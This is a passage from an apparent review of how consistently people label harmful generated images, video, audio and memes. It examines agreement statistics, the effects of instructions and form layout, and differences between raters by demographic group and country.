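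For this reason, the agreement score of 0.24 among Rastogi and colleagues' crowd raters is weak evidence of how much the public would agree about ordinary images. The experts in the other studies might also have had low agreement on contested items. A fair test would have to give both groups the same images.

Researchers who build text benchmarks for hate speech often remove difficult items before they measure agreement. *SGHateCheck* (2024), which covers languages of Singapore, dropped sentences on which raters had no majority or chose a label other than the intended one. Alpha on the remaining sentences was above 0.667 for every language. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a similar project for Southeast Asia, assembled a control set of sentences that raters had labeled unanimously. Agreement on that set was nearly perfect, as the researchers had expected, but it was lower on hate speech questions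 elsewhere in the dataset.

This filtering is reasonable if the aim is a set of test questions with undisputed answers. But the resulting alpha only describes agreement on the remaining questions, so it is not a valid estimate of how well people agree about hate speech in general.

Selection can also happen earlier, when researchers collect the material. Agreement in *AfriHate* (2025), a set of social-media posts in African languages, ranged from 0.46 to 0.81 across languages. The researchers suggest that two of the highest figures, for Kinyarwanda and Twi, may be high because people had picked out only potentially abusive posts by hand. For Hausa and Zulu, they point to filtering before the main round of rating.

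That study used Randolph's kappa, which makes selection harder to spot. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, however common each label is, so two raters who agree on 96% of yes-or-no items always get 0.92. For the same level of agreement, Cohen's kappa would be lower if nearly every post in the set were abusive, but Randolph's would not change.

Studies of generated media can report higher agreement if they leave out a category that raters often dispute. Peng and colleagues excluded biased opinions from their image tasks because they considered visual bias too dependent on culture and interpretation. Their figures for images therefore don't cover stereotypes, which were among the hardest things for Giakoumoglou and colleagues' raters to agree on.

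### Video and audio

There is much less evidence on video than on images, and the main figure for generated video is the 0.933 from Jiang and colleagues. Their experts' labels were much less lopsided than those for the animal images of Chu and colleagues. The kappa and the share of unanimous answers together imply that about three-quarters of the experts' ratings were "harmful".

The researchers had written each request to produce one particular harm, and the experts judged only whether the video showed that harm. This is easier than deciding whether a video is harmful in any way. The single coefficient also covers everything from gore and nudity to discrimination and politically sensitive content, so it could hide large differences in agreement between these categories.

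In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) had seven volunteers, all native Arabic speakers, label every joke in a collection as harmful or safe. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 for 3,000 written jokes, 0.84 for 6,005 images and 0.81 for 1,202 short real videos. Agreement was slightly lower for video, but the jokes differed from one medium to the next, so the medium may not be the cause.

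The figures are also hard to reconcile. The study reports 87.6% raw agreement on the videos, 86% of which were labelled "harmful". If raw agreement means the share of matching pairs of ratings, as it usually does, kappa should be about 0.48, not the reported 0.81. If it instead means the share of videos on which all seven raters agreed, the video result fits, but the same definition doesn't fit the text result. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that people agree about harmful video.

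The design of other video projects leaves little disagreement to measure. For *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,379 videos, a model proposed questions and answers, and four trained raters checked them. The raters could set aside difficult cases to be reassigned or removed, and a senior rater made the final decision. Seeing a proposed answer first may lead raters to accept it when they would otherwise have disagreed, and the hardest videos may be missing from the final dataset.

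Figures for audio are even scarcer, and the available ones come from real recordings. Eleven native speakers spent about 900 hours labelling Mandarin speech for *ToxicTone* (2025). Four of them judged each clip, and a fifth broke any two-two tie. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four raters labelled the same 158 segments of Punjabi songs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.57 for the severity of the harmful content and 0.25 for the sentiment of the segment.

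The song researchers warn that their figures for rare categories are unstable. So few segments contained casteism or religious abuse that the coefficient could shift noticeably if one rater changed their mind. Larger datasets can have the same problem. *ToxicTone* has nearly 5,800 clips of bullying but fewer than 400 with pornographic language, so any estimate of agreement on sexual speech would rest on a small part of the data.

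## How far do the instructions and the questions shape the answer?

Small teams with guidelines usually agree more than crowd raters who give their own view, but the studies behind that comparison also used different people and items. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) changed only the instructions. They randomly assigned 60 crowd raters in the UK to three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. These were real posts, not generated media, and an earlier set of three raters had split two to one on each of them.

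The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what others might think. The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and was told to ignore their own feelings and given a link to detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members.

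| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues call the first task descriptive, because the answers describe what the raters believe, and the second prescriptive, because the raters apply a belief that someone else has written down. Prevalence does not explain the jump in kappa, since the published figures imply that the less common label made up 17% to 21% of the answers in all three groups.

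Raters in the third group were asked about a rule, but they agreed with each other no better than people giving their own opinion. A project that gives its raters only a category name and a one-line definition is therefore probably collecting opinions too, even if it presents them as applications of a policy.

### The case for a rule and the case for an open question

A company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs labels that follow the policy. In a prescriptive task, disagreement also shows the company what to fix, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders can also read and dispute a written rule, such as *GuardPaint*'s rule that nudity in classical art is safe, but they can't dispute a rater's private habit of excusing such nudity.

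However, someone has to choose the rule. If the guidelines on religious hatred don't mention dietary law, raters will consistently mark the cheeseburger picture as acceptable. An open question gives a rater who knows about the law a chance to object.

Open questions also have drawbacks. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Researchers can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual opinion, and a majority vote discards the minority views that the question was meant to collect. Asking five raters an open question and taking the majority vote is therefore a poor method, because the result reflects neither a stated rule nor the distribution of opinion.

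Descriptive answers also depend on what raters have in mind when they give them. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate synthetic posts about immigration, religion or gender, chosen because people from different backgrounds were likely to read them differently. Before rating, 60 of the raters read about a public dispute and talked with a chatbot about their own experiences. The chatbot then turned the conversation into a short first-person account. The other 44 rated the posts without this preparation.

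After the conversation with the chatbot, the average harm score was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 without it, and raters chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of posts instead of 9.5%. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.11 to 0.07. The raters who had talked to the chatbot knew that the study was about lived experience, so some may have felt that the researchers expected them to find harm. But that doesn't easily explain the scores for posts about gender, which spread out in both directions while their average hardly changed (2.94 without the conversation, 2.88 with it). The gender result is tentative because it comes from six posts and 24 raters.

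### Is it there, or does it break the rule?

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of asking raters whether something breaks a rule. The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. One group of raters saw a list of features, such as high skin exposure, and ticked those present in a real photograph or comment. The researchers counted any tick as a violation. Another group saw the code itself and judged whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, with 20 raters per item in each group.

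The two methods should give the same result, but ticking features produced more violations under all four codes. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the raters who didn't know the code what setting the items were for didn't remove the difference. Raters who knew the code also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often, so they seem to have viewed the items more leniently. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

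This matters for generated media because safety datasets often derive "unsafe" from a list of ticked harms. The gap could be smaller there, since a rater who condemns a generated picture isn't accusing the person in it of anything. (Balagopalan and colleagues also use the word "descriptive", but for questions about features. In their terms, both of the tasks that Röttger and colleagues compare are descriptive.)

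### What raters write when there is a comment box

*Just a strange pic* provides the best evidence on how people reason about generated images. Its 637 crowd raters scored harm on a five-point scale, ticked reasons from a list and could add a comment. They were instructed to draw on their own values and experiences, so the task was descriptive.

The raters left 5,372 comments on 1,000 prompt-image pairs, or about one comment for every six ratings. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 raters, or one in seven, wrote more than 20 each and together supplied at least 35% of the comments. The researchers looked for themes in the most-discussed pairs first and then worked down. The themes they found are a good guide to what raters can be thinking, but not to how common each thought is.

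Fear was the most frequent emotion in the raters' comments, with 233 mentions. Raters also expressed confusion (168 comments), sadness (62) and amusement. Nearly half of the mentions of fear concerned violent images, but the next largest share concerned images that the rater had marked as not harmful. The list of reasons had no option for an image that is frightening but harmless, so only the comments recorded this reaction.

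The comments also suggest that nudity distracts raters from other concerns. Raters who noticed it sometimes passed over a stereotype in the same picture. The researchers propose asking for a primary and a secondary harm, which would at least let raters record the stereotype too.

To count moral reasons, the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to label the comments by six types of moral concern. It labelled 24.4% of comments with at least one type, compared with 7.0% of prompts. Comments about care (protecting others from harm), equality and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination) were associated with higher harm scores, and the link was strongest for purity.

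These results are shaky because the model was bad at the task. The researchers tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained raters had already labelled, and *Just a strange pic* gives the accuracy for each concern:

| Moral concern | Share of true cases found | Share of the model's tags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 42% | 75% |
| Equality | 34% | 57% |
| Authority | 32% | 51% |
| Loyalty | 28% | 37% |
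| Purity | 20% | 31% |
| Proportionality (reward according to merit) | 19% | 53% |

The strongest link is thus for purity, the concern that GPT-4o tagged least accurately. Random errors would normally weaken a link, but these errors may not be random. If GPT-4o tags any comment containing "vile" or "disgusting" as purity, the tag mostly identifies people who strongly disliked the picture, and they would give high harm scores whether or not purity was their concern.

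The researchers also conclude that the instructions influenced the raters' moral judgments. Their study can't establish this, because every rater had the same instructions.

### Distorted faces and red paint

Many of the images contained errors, and the instructions gave no guidance on them. Some raters treated a distorted face as a technical flaw. One wrote that an image was harmless and the man in it "just has a bit of a distorted face". Another rater thought a distorted face in a different image showed pain. Two raters who interpret the same distortion in these different ways will give different harm scores even if they hold identical views about violence.

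A mismatch between the prompt and the picture has a similar effect. One picture, generated from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man, appeared to show a man covered in blood. Raters ticked "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" 4 times. In the comments, some judged only what they saw. Others pointed out that the red was described as paint, and one thought the picture was scary only for someone who didn't know that.

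The prompt's innocent wording may have misled the second group. Participants in the Nibbler contest looked for innocent wording that produces harmful pictures, so the word "paint" is weak evidence that the picture is harmless. Someone who came across the picture online wouldn't see the prompt. The instructions asked for an opinion of the image, but raters often judged the prompt as well, and several called a picture fine while objecting to its prompt. Separate questions about the prompt and the image would show which of the two a rater objected to.

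The researchers don't estimate how much distortion or mismatch changed the scores. Measuring this would require showing raters the same scene with and without the distortion, or with and without the prompt. The researchers expect distortion to matter less as image models improve, though errors could persist for groups that are rare in the training data.

### Harmful to you or harmful to others?

The raters in *Just a strange pic* scored each image twice, first for how harmful or offensive they found it and then for how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find it. On average, 79% of raters gave a higher score for other people and 11% gave a higher score for themselves. The average gap was roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This is large when the average score for harm to oneself was only about 0.9. (The gap also varied with gender and ethnicity.)

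The two averages should be closer. If everyone had correctly guessed how a typical fellow rater would react, the averages would match, because each rater is one of the "other people" the rest were thinking about. Perhaps people overestimate how easily others take offence, or perhaps they read "any other people" as "anyone at all" and imagined the most sensitive viewer they could. Asking about "most people" might have produced a smaller gap.

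Raters agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves, with agreement scores of 0.658 and 0.568 (higher means more agreement), although the researchers write that raters were more consistent about harm to themselves. Agreement may have been higher for harm to others because people share an idea of what the public finds offensive but differ in what they can tolerate themselves.

Many forms ask whether an image is harmful without saying who might be harmed, so raters may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Röttger and colleagues avoided this in their descriptive task by telling raters to disregard other people's reactions.

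### Rules written for one community

A written rule can also cover harms that most raters wouldn't recognise. Xu and colleagues worked with disability experts who tested image models, collected recurring mistakes and turned them into rules. Two disability organisations then checked and refined the rules. The six rules for pictures of blind people prohibit blindfolds outside sport and guide canes that point upwards, for example, and the six for pictures of people with dwarfism prohibit showing adults as children or fantasy characters.

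Another rule prohibits leaving out people with dwarfism altogether. When a prompt asked for a professional with dwarfism at the front of a meeting, one model showed someone of average proportions. A crowd rater would be unlikely to call this picture harmful, but it is unsafe under the rules. Two existing safety classifiers had passed every image in the dataset, while the experts found violations in 32% of the blindness images and 38% of the dwarfism images.

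As an earlier section described, the experts' kappa was 0.65 for blindness and 0.97 for dwarfism. The figures for single rules vary much more:

| What the rule prohibits | Set | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No person with dwarfism in the picture | dwarfism | 96% | 0.91 |
| Inappropriate eye coverings | blindness | 96% | 0.80 |
| Mishandled guide cane | blindness | 97% | 0.76 |
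| Distorted body | blindness | 88% | 0.41 |
| Adult with dwarfism shown as a child | dwarfism | 97% | 0.22 |
| Walking stick used to navigate | blindness | 96% | 0.00 |

The last two harms were rare in the test sample of 100 images, so their kappas mean little. The disagreement over distorted bodies is clearer, because when one expert saw such a distortion, another saw it only 47% of the time. Even with a rule that counts distortion as harm, raters can still disagree about which distortions count.

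The experts found no violations of the other four dwarfism rules in the sample. The kappa of 0.97 therefore mainly reflects whether they could tell that a picture showed someone with dwarfism. It is weak evidence that they would agree about fantasy characters or demeaning costumes.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, experts found that about 35% of the images broke rules that two disability organisations had reviewed. The experts were researchers with long-standing ties to disability communities, and they had helped to write the rules. Xu and colleagues describe the rule-breaking images as ones that these communities consider harmful, but did not ask community members to rate the images, to spare them offensive pictures.

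Close agreement among such experts shows only that people who know the rules well can apply some of them consistently, such as the ones on eye coverings and guide canes. The sample contained too few violations of most of the twelve rules to show whether experts apply those consistently too. Agreement among people who had no part in writing the rules would show that the wording is clear. To find out whether the rules cover what blind people and people with dwarfism find hurtful, researchers would have to ask some of them an open question and compare their answers with the rules. Images could be described in words for blind participants.

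### The order and layout of the questions

The layout of a form can change the results even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowd raters in the US to five versions of a form. All five asked whether real tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language, and a tweet could contain both.

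| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters found a quarter more hate speech with the fourth layout than with the first. They also found slightly more when the hate speech question came first. Order had a bigger effect in an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues summarise, where raters called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Raters who have already called a tweet offensive may feel less need to call it hateful as well. In the versions where raters went through all the tweets twice, tiredness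 may also have lowered the figures for the second pass.

The order of the questions doesn't always affect the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between asking about a violation before and after asking about the features behind it.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, probably because a rater can tick one box and move on, while separate questions require a decision about each harm. Forms for rating generated images often list the harms together in this way, as the one in *Just a strange pic* does. This may be another reason its raters noted nudity and passed over stereotypes, though the experiment with tweets can't show how large the effect is for pictures.

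Scores on a scale can also depend on the items just before. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater noticed giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. If the same happens with harm ratings, a mildly violent picture will score lower after a series of gory ones. Showing each rater the pictures in a different random order keeps this effect from favouring particular pictures, but it lowers agreement. With one fixed order, agreement may look better because every rater's scores shift in the same direction.

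## Do age, gender and ethnicity change what raters call harmful?

Raters who answer the same questions about the same image still disagree, and some of that disagreement may depend on their age, gender or ethnicity. The main evidence for generated images is DIVE, a dataset that Rastogi and colleagues built from crowd raters' answers. Women gave somewhat higher harm scores than men, Black raters gave higher scores than White raters, and the average scores for the three generations of raters were almost identical.

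### How the researchers chose the images and the raters

The 1,000 prompt-image pairs came from the Nibbler contest: 450 showed some form of bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. Each pair already had six votes, one from the participant and five from the professional raters. Within each topic, Rastogi and colleagues first took the pairs with a three-three split, then added less evenly divided ones to fill the remaining places. About half of the contest's pairs had five or six votes for "unsafe", but only 11% of the final set did. On 366 pairs in the final set, only the participant had voted "unsafe".

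The researchers crossed two genders, three generations (18–27, 28–43, and 44 or older) and five ethnicities, which gave 30 groups. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each, and 637 raters remained after quality checks. Recruiting about equally from each group keeps those that are larger in the population from dominating the results. But the 20 to 30 ratings per image were spread over all 30 groups, so each image usually got only one rating from each group.

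The pool of raters was also narrow. They all came from one recruitment website, lived in the US or the UK, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. The main comparisons combine the two countries and leave out non-binary people. All the raters had agreed in advance to see harmful content, so the people most upset by such pictures probably did not take part.

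Two of the ethnic labels are broader than they sound. "South Asian" includes Southeast Asian raters, and "East Asian" includes Middle Eastern ones.

### How large are the average differences?

Raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others from 0 to 4. The averages were:

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
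| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 or older | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Rastogi and colleagues also estimated the probability that a score from one group exceeds a score from another, after matching the raters on their other traits and the images on topic. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. For harm to self, the probability was 0.55 that a woman's score exceeded a man's, 0.57 that a Black rater's exceeded a White rater's, and 0.503 that a score from the youngest generation exceeded one from the oldest.

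A tie usually counts as half a win for each side in this statistic. If 40 of every 100 comparisons were ties, 0.55 would mean that the woman's score was higher in 35 and the man's in 25. With the same share of ties, the split would be 37 to 23 for Black and White raters and 30.3 to 29.7 for the youngest and oldest generations.

All three differences were statistically significant, but the tests did not adjust for each person supplying about 50 scores. A few unusually strict raters in one generation could therefore produce a gap of 0.503 that appears significant.

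The differences by gender and ethnicity are more reliable than the difference by age. Even if raters' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is high for this scale, the gap between women and men would be more than three standard errors, and the gap between Black and White raters more than four. The gap between the youngest and oldest generations would be about an eighth of one standard error. The averages therefore give little support for the statement by Rastogi and colleagues (2024) that Gen-Z raters, like women, are more likely to flag images.

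Groups differed less when they estimated harm to others. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Asking raters only whether an image is harmful "to people" may therefore hide some of the difference between groups.

### Are some groups more united than others?

Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index to measure whether members of a group agree with each other, which average scores don't show. The index is above 1 when members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The researchers used the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

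| | 18–27 | 28–43 | 44 or older | All ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| White | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Latinx | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| South Asian | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| East Asian | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| All ethnicities | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.97 | |

The researchers tested 41 groups, including ones that crossed gender with age or ethnicity. After they corrected for the number of tests, the index remained significant for only three groups: Black raters as a whole, Black raters aged 18–27 and Black raters aged 28–43. The two younger Black groups had a higher index than any group defined by a single trait. Comparing only generations would have shown almost no effect, because the index for all raters under 28 was just 1.04.

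Black raters under 28 had a reliability of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else. The whole pool's reliability was also 0.24, so these raters agreed with others about as well as raters in the study generally did, but they agreed more with each other. A reliability of 0.33 is still low, and two young Black raters would often give the same image different scores.

Each group combining an age with an ethnicity gave only about two ratings per image, so the estimates for these groups rely on little data. Rastogi and colleagues describe groups that combine age, gender and ethnicity as more united than single categories, but they publish index values only for groups defined by one or two traits. Each of the 30 three-trait groups gave about one rating per image, so agreement within them can hardly be measured.

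The low values for East Asian raters may reflect a hidden division, since that category combined people from two very different regions.

The choice of images matters too. The prompts mentioned Black people more than any other ethnic group, and women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys. Black raters therefore saw more pictures that might be about people like them. If the set had included more pictures of South Asian people, for example, a different group's ratings might have stood out.

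### Which images would one group flag and the rest pass?

Rastogi and colleagues ran a simulation to see how the choice of raters would affect an ordinary safety evaluation with five ratings per image. For each image, they drew five ratings at random from one group and five from everyone else. They averaged each set and called the image unsafe if the average was above a threshold. After 100 repetitions, they kept the images that one set flagged and the other passed in at least half of them.

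The results depended on the type of harm:

- Bias: South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that everyone else passed. White raters passed 17 that everyone else flagged. The youngest generation flagged more than the older two.
- Violence: South Asian and Black raters flagged several images that others passed. Age made little difference.
- Sexual content: South Asian raters again flagged several images that others passed, and age made little difference.

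Women flagged 9 to 14 images in each category that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged.

A developer who left out one of these three ethnic groups could end up with different labels on 24 to 28 bias images, about 6% of the category.

The 100 repetitions might make that estimate seem more reliable than it is. Each ethnic group supplied about six ratings per image, so repeatedly drawing five of them mostly reuses the same answers and can't show whether six other Black raters would have flagged the same image. Any six people will also differ from the rest on some images by chance, and repeating the analysis with randomly formed groups would show how many.

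The simulation also doesn't separate general strictness from concern about particular images. Black raters gave higher scores on average, so their scores would put more borderline images over a fixed threshold even if they ranked the images in the same order as White raters did.

### Do groups use the harm scale in the same way?

A score of 3 may mean a serious problem to one rater and a mild one to another. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the same 1,000 images. Nobody can observe the true severity of a harm, so the study compared each group's scores with the professional raters' votes and with the scores of all the other crowd raters as substitutes.

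They used two measures. The first, weighted recall area, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. The second, monotonic precision area, shows whether each step up the scale is informative. For each score, the researchers calculate the share of images that the reference raters called unsafe. The measure is high if this share rises steadily with the score, and it falls if a higher score has a smaller share.

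Suppose that professionals rejected 30% of the images that a group scored 1, 30% of the 2s, 30% of the 3s and 80% of the 4s. A 4 from this group would be a useful warning, but professionals would be no more likely to reject a 3 than a 1. East Asian raters' scores had a similar problem, since the share of images that professionals rejected didn't rise consistently from 1 to 3.

When Mishra and colleagues used the professionals' votes as the standard, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision but separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did. For sexual content, Latinx raters had a monotonic precision of 0.34, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for the other ethnic groups. They gave a randomly chosen unsafe image a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 62% of the time, close to the other groups' 64% to 66%. The difference would hardly be noticeable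 to someone who uses only a safe-or-unsafe cutoff, but it might be to someone who trains a model on the exact scores.

The ranking changed when the other crowd raters became the standard. Black groups then had the lowest results on both measures. A group that notices a harm most people miss will do badly when the majority is the standard, so these results don't mean that Black raters were careless or misunderstood the scale. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

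One proposed explanation for why Black raters matched the professionals better is that the professionals' guidelines cover harms to historically marginalised groups. This is doubtful, because the professionals had rarely recognised the stereotypes that contest participants reported.

### What did the earlier work on chatbots find?

The image study follows the design of an earlier study of text, *DICES Dataset* (2023). Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced pool of raters, 123 raters in the US each judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions, and a single "yes" marked a conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104.

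Every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from one group seeing worse material. Each conversation also has enough ratings to compare groups on it alone, which is much harder with six ratings per ethnic group.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. With groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in fifty, so a few of the 350 conversations would probably show one even if Black and White raters judged alike. Chance is a less convincing explanation for this conversation because of the history of lynching in the United States.

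Across the whole dataset, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity alone after accounting for other traits. Combinations of traits mattered more: South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women's odds of reporting one were about half those of White men. An analysis by ethnicity alone would average these women with the men in their groups and could miss both patterns.

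Patterns from text don't necessarily carry over to images. Aroyo and colleagues found that, for text, Latinx raters agreed with each other more than any other ethnic group did. In the image study, Latinx raters' agreement was close to the average for the whole pool.

### How well do these traits predict a person's ratings?

Groups can differ on average even if a person's traits poorly predict that person's answers. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how well traits predict individual ratings in five collections of text ratings, including DICES. They trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the rater's ID number.

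When the training data included other ratings by the same people, the four traits improved the predictions a little. The ID number improved them much more, and adding the traits to the ID did not improve them further. For people not in the training data, the traits made almost no difference.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the small gain came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, such as the only Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree. The list of traits was enough to identify such a person. Raters with common combinations showed no consistent gain, so the model had mainly learned the habits of individuals.

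This is good evidence against guessing a person's ratings from a demographic profile, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ. In the test with new raters, the safety data had only 86 people to learn from, a small number for finding patterns in combinations of four traits. Results also vary between datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic traits improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

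Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect more directly in *PluriHarms*. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 written requests to an AI system. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%. This difference is partly due to the study's design, because the requests ranged from harmless to extreme. Request features would explain less of the variation if the requests were more similar.

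Raters' online experiences and political views were also linked to their ratings. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm scores, while race and ethnicity were not significant predictors on their own. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of election-related posts, more conservative raters used the "hate speech" label more often, but the correlation was only 0.14.

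### Why do some demographic effects disappear?

Studies disagree partly because they use different statistical methods. If an analysis treats all ratings as independent, a few unusually strict women can make women in general look stricter than men. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating a separate baseline for each rater.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used such models on four datasets of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive text. In two of the four, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found demographic effects, and Maurer and colleagues think their own analysis may not have found them because it included personal baselines. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also reports no significant effect of gender on tweet labels in a model that allows for differences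 between raters and between tweets.

Some combinations of rater and text still affected the scores. In one dataset, hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones. In another, women seemed to give higher scores to texts with slurs about prostitution.

But not all of these patterns are stable. When Maurer and colleagues split one dataset's raters into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who finds a group difference in one set of raters should therefore check that it appears in another set before relying on it.

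### Small averages and large exceptions

The results of the image study and the prediction studies conflict less than their conclusions do. If individual harm scores in the image study have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is plausible for scores with many zeros and an average just under 1, gender and ethnicity together explain about 2% of the variation. That is close to Li and colleagues' figure. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics "a crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, which is too strong if it means that demographics predict what a particular person will say.

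A 2% effect can still matter for a large project. Replacing five White raters with five Black raters would raise an image's expected score by 0.43. On any one image, two panels of five from the same group would often differ by that much by chance. Over 1,000 images with many different raters, these chance differences mostly cancel out, but the 0.43 difference between the groups remains.

A small average gap can also include large differences on a few items. Black and White raters differed by 34 percentage points on the lynching example. If two groups differed that much on one conversation in twenty and agreed on all the others, the average gap would be only 1.7 points, and knowing a rater's group would barely improve a model's predictions. The labels on those conversations would still depend heavily on which raters the developer hired.

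One response is to choose raters to suit each item. Maurer and colleagues suggest, for example, that many women from different backgrounds should rate texts that contain slurs against women. This is harder with generated pictures, which often contain no words to search for. Someone first has to notice which group a picture might insult, and people outside that group may not recognise the insult.

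## Do people in different countries judge the same content differently?

Everyone who rated the generated images in the DIVE study lived in the US or the UK, so the results can't show how people in Mexico or India would judge the same pictures. *Multi3Hate* comes closest to a direct test, although it used ordinary internet memes, not generated media. Panels of raters in five countries judged the same 300 memes, and on average the majority votes of any two countries matched on 74% of them. Most of the disagreement between countries would also arise between any two small groups of people, but nationality adds to it.

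### The same 300 memes in five languages

The researchers collected English captions from a website where people add their own text to stock meme pictures. The topics were religion, nationality, ethnicity, transgender people, feminism and the police. They removed captions that relied on wordplay, translated the rest into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin with Google Translate, and had native speakers correct the translations. The picture stayed the same in every version.

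The 445 raters were native speakers from the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China who had spent most of their lives in their own country. They read a United Nations definition of hate speech in their own language, then marked each meme as hate speech, not hate speech or "I don't know". At least five people rated each version, and their majority vote became the country's label.

| Country | Raters | Memes labelled hateful |
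| --- | --- | --- |
| USA | 105 | 51% |
| Mexico | 101 | 55% |
| Germany | 103 | 59% |
| India | 66 | 60% |
| China | 70 | 63% |

The shares are high partly because the researchers used a first round of ratings to pick a set that was about 40% hateful, 40% harmless and 20% disputed, so the differences between countries are more informative than the shares themselves.

The USA and India agreed on only 67% of the memes, the lowest figure for any pair. Together with the shares in the table, this means that India flagged about 63 memes that the USA passed, and the USA flagged about 36 that India passed. If the only difference were that Indian raters were stricter, the two countries would have disagreed on 9% of the memes, the gap between their shares, rather than 33%. A developer therefore couldn't reconcile the two sets of labels by making one panel's standard stricter or more lenient.

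All five countries gave the same label to 44% of the memes. On another 30%, one country differed from the other four, and on the remaining 26% the countries split three to two. (Those shares imply an average agreement of about 72%, slightly below the published 74%.)

### How much of the disagreement comes from nationality?

Two panels of five Americans would also disagree on some memes, so the 74% figure needs a baseline for comparison. To get one, the researchers pooled the ratings from all five countries, drew two random groups of five for each meme, and checked whether the two majority votes matched. Over 30,000 repetitions, the mixed groups agreed on an average of 79% of the memes, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points.

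The average for pairs of countries was 2.7 standard deviations below that, and the figure for the USA and India was about six below. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The only pairs that did not differ significantly from the mixed groups were Germany with the USA, Germany with Mexico, and Germany with China.

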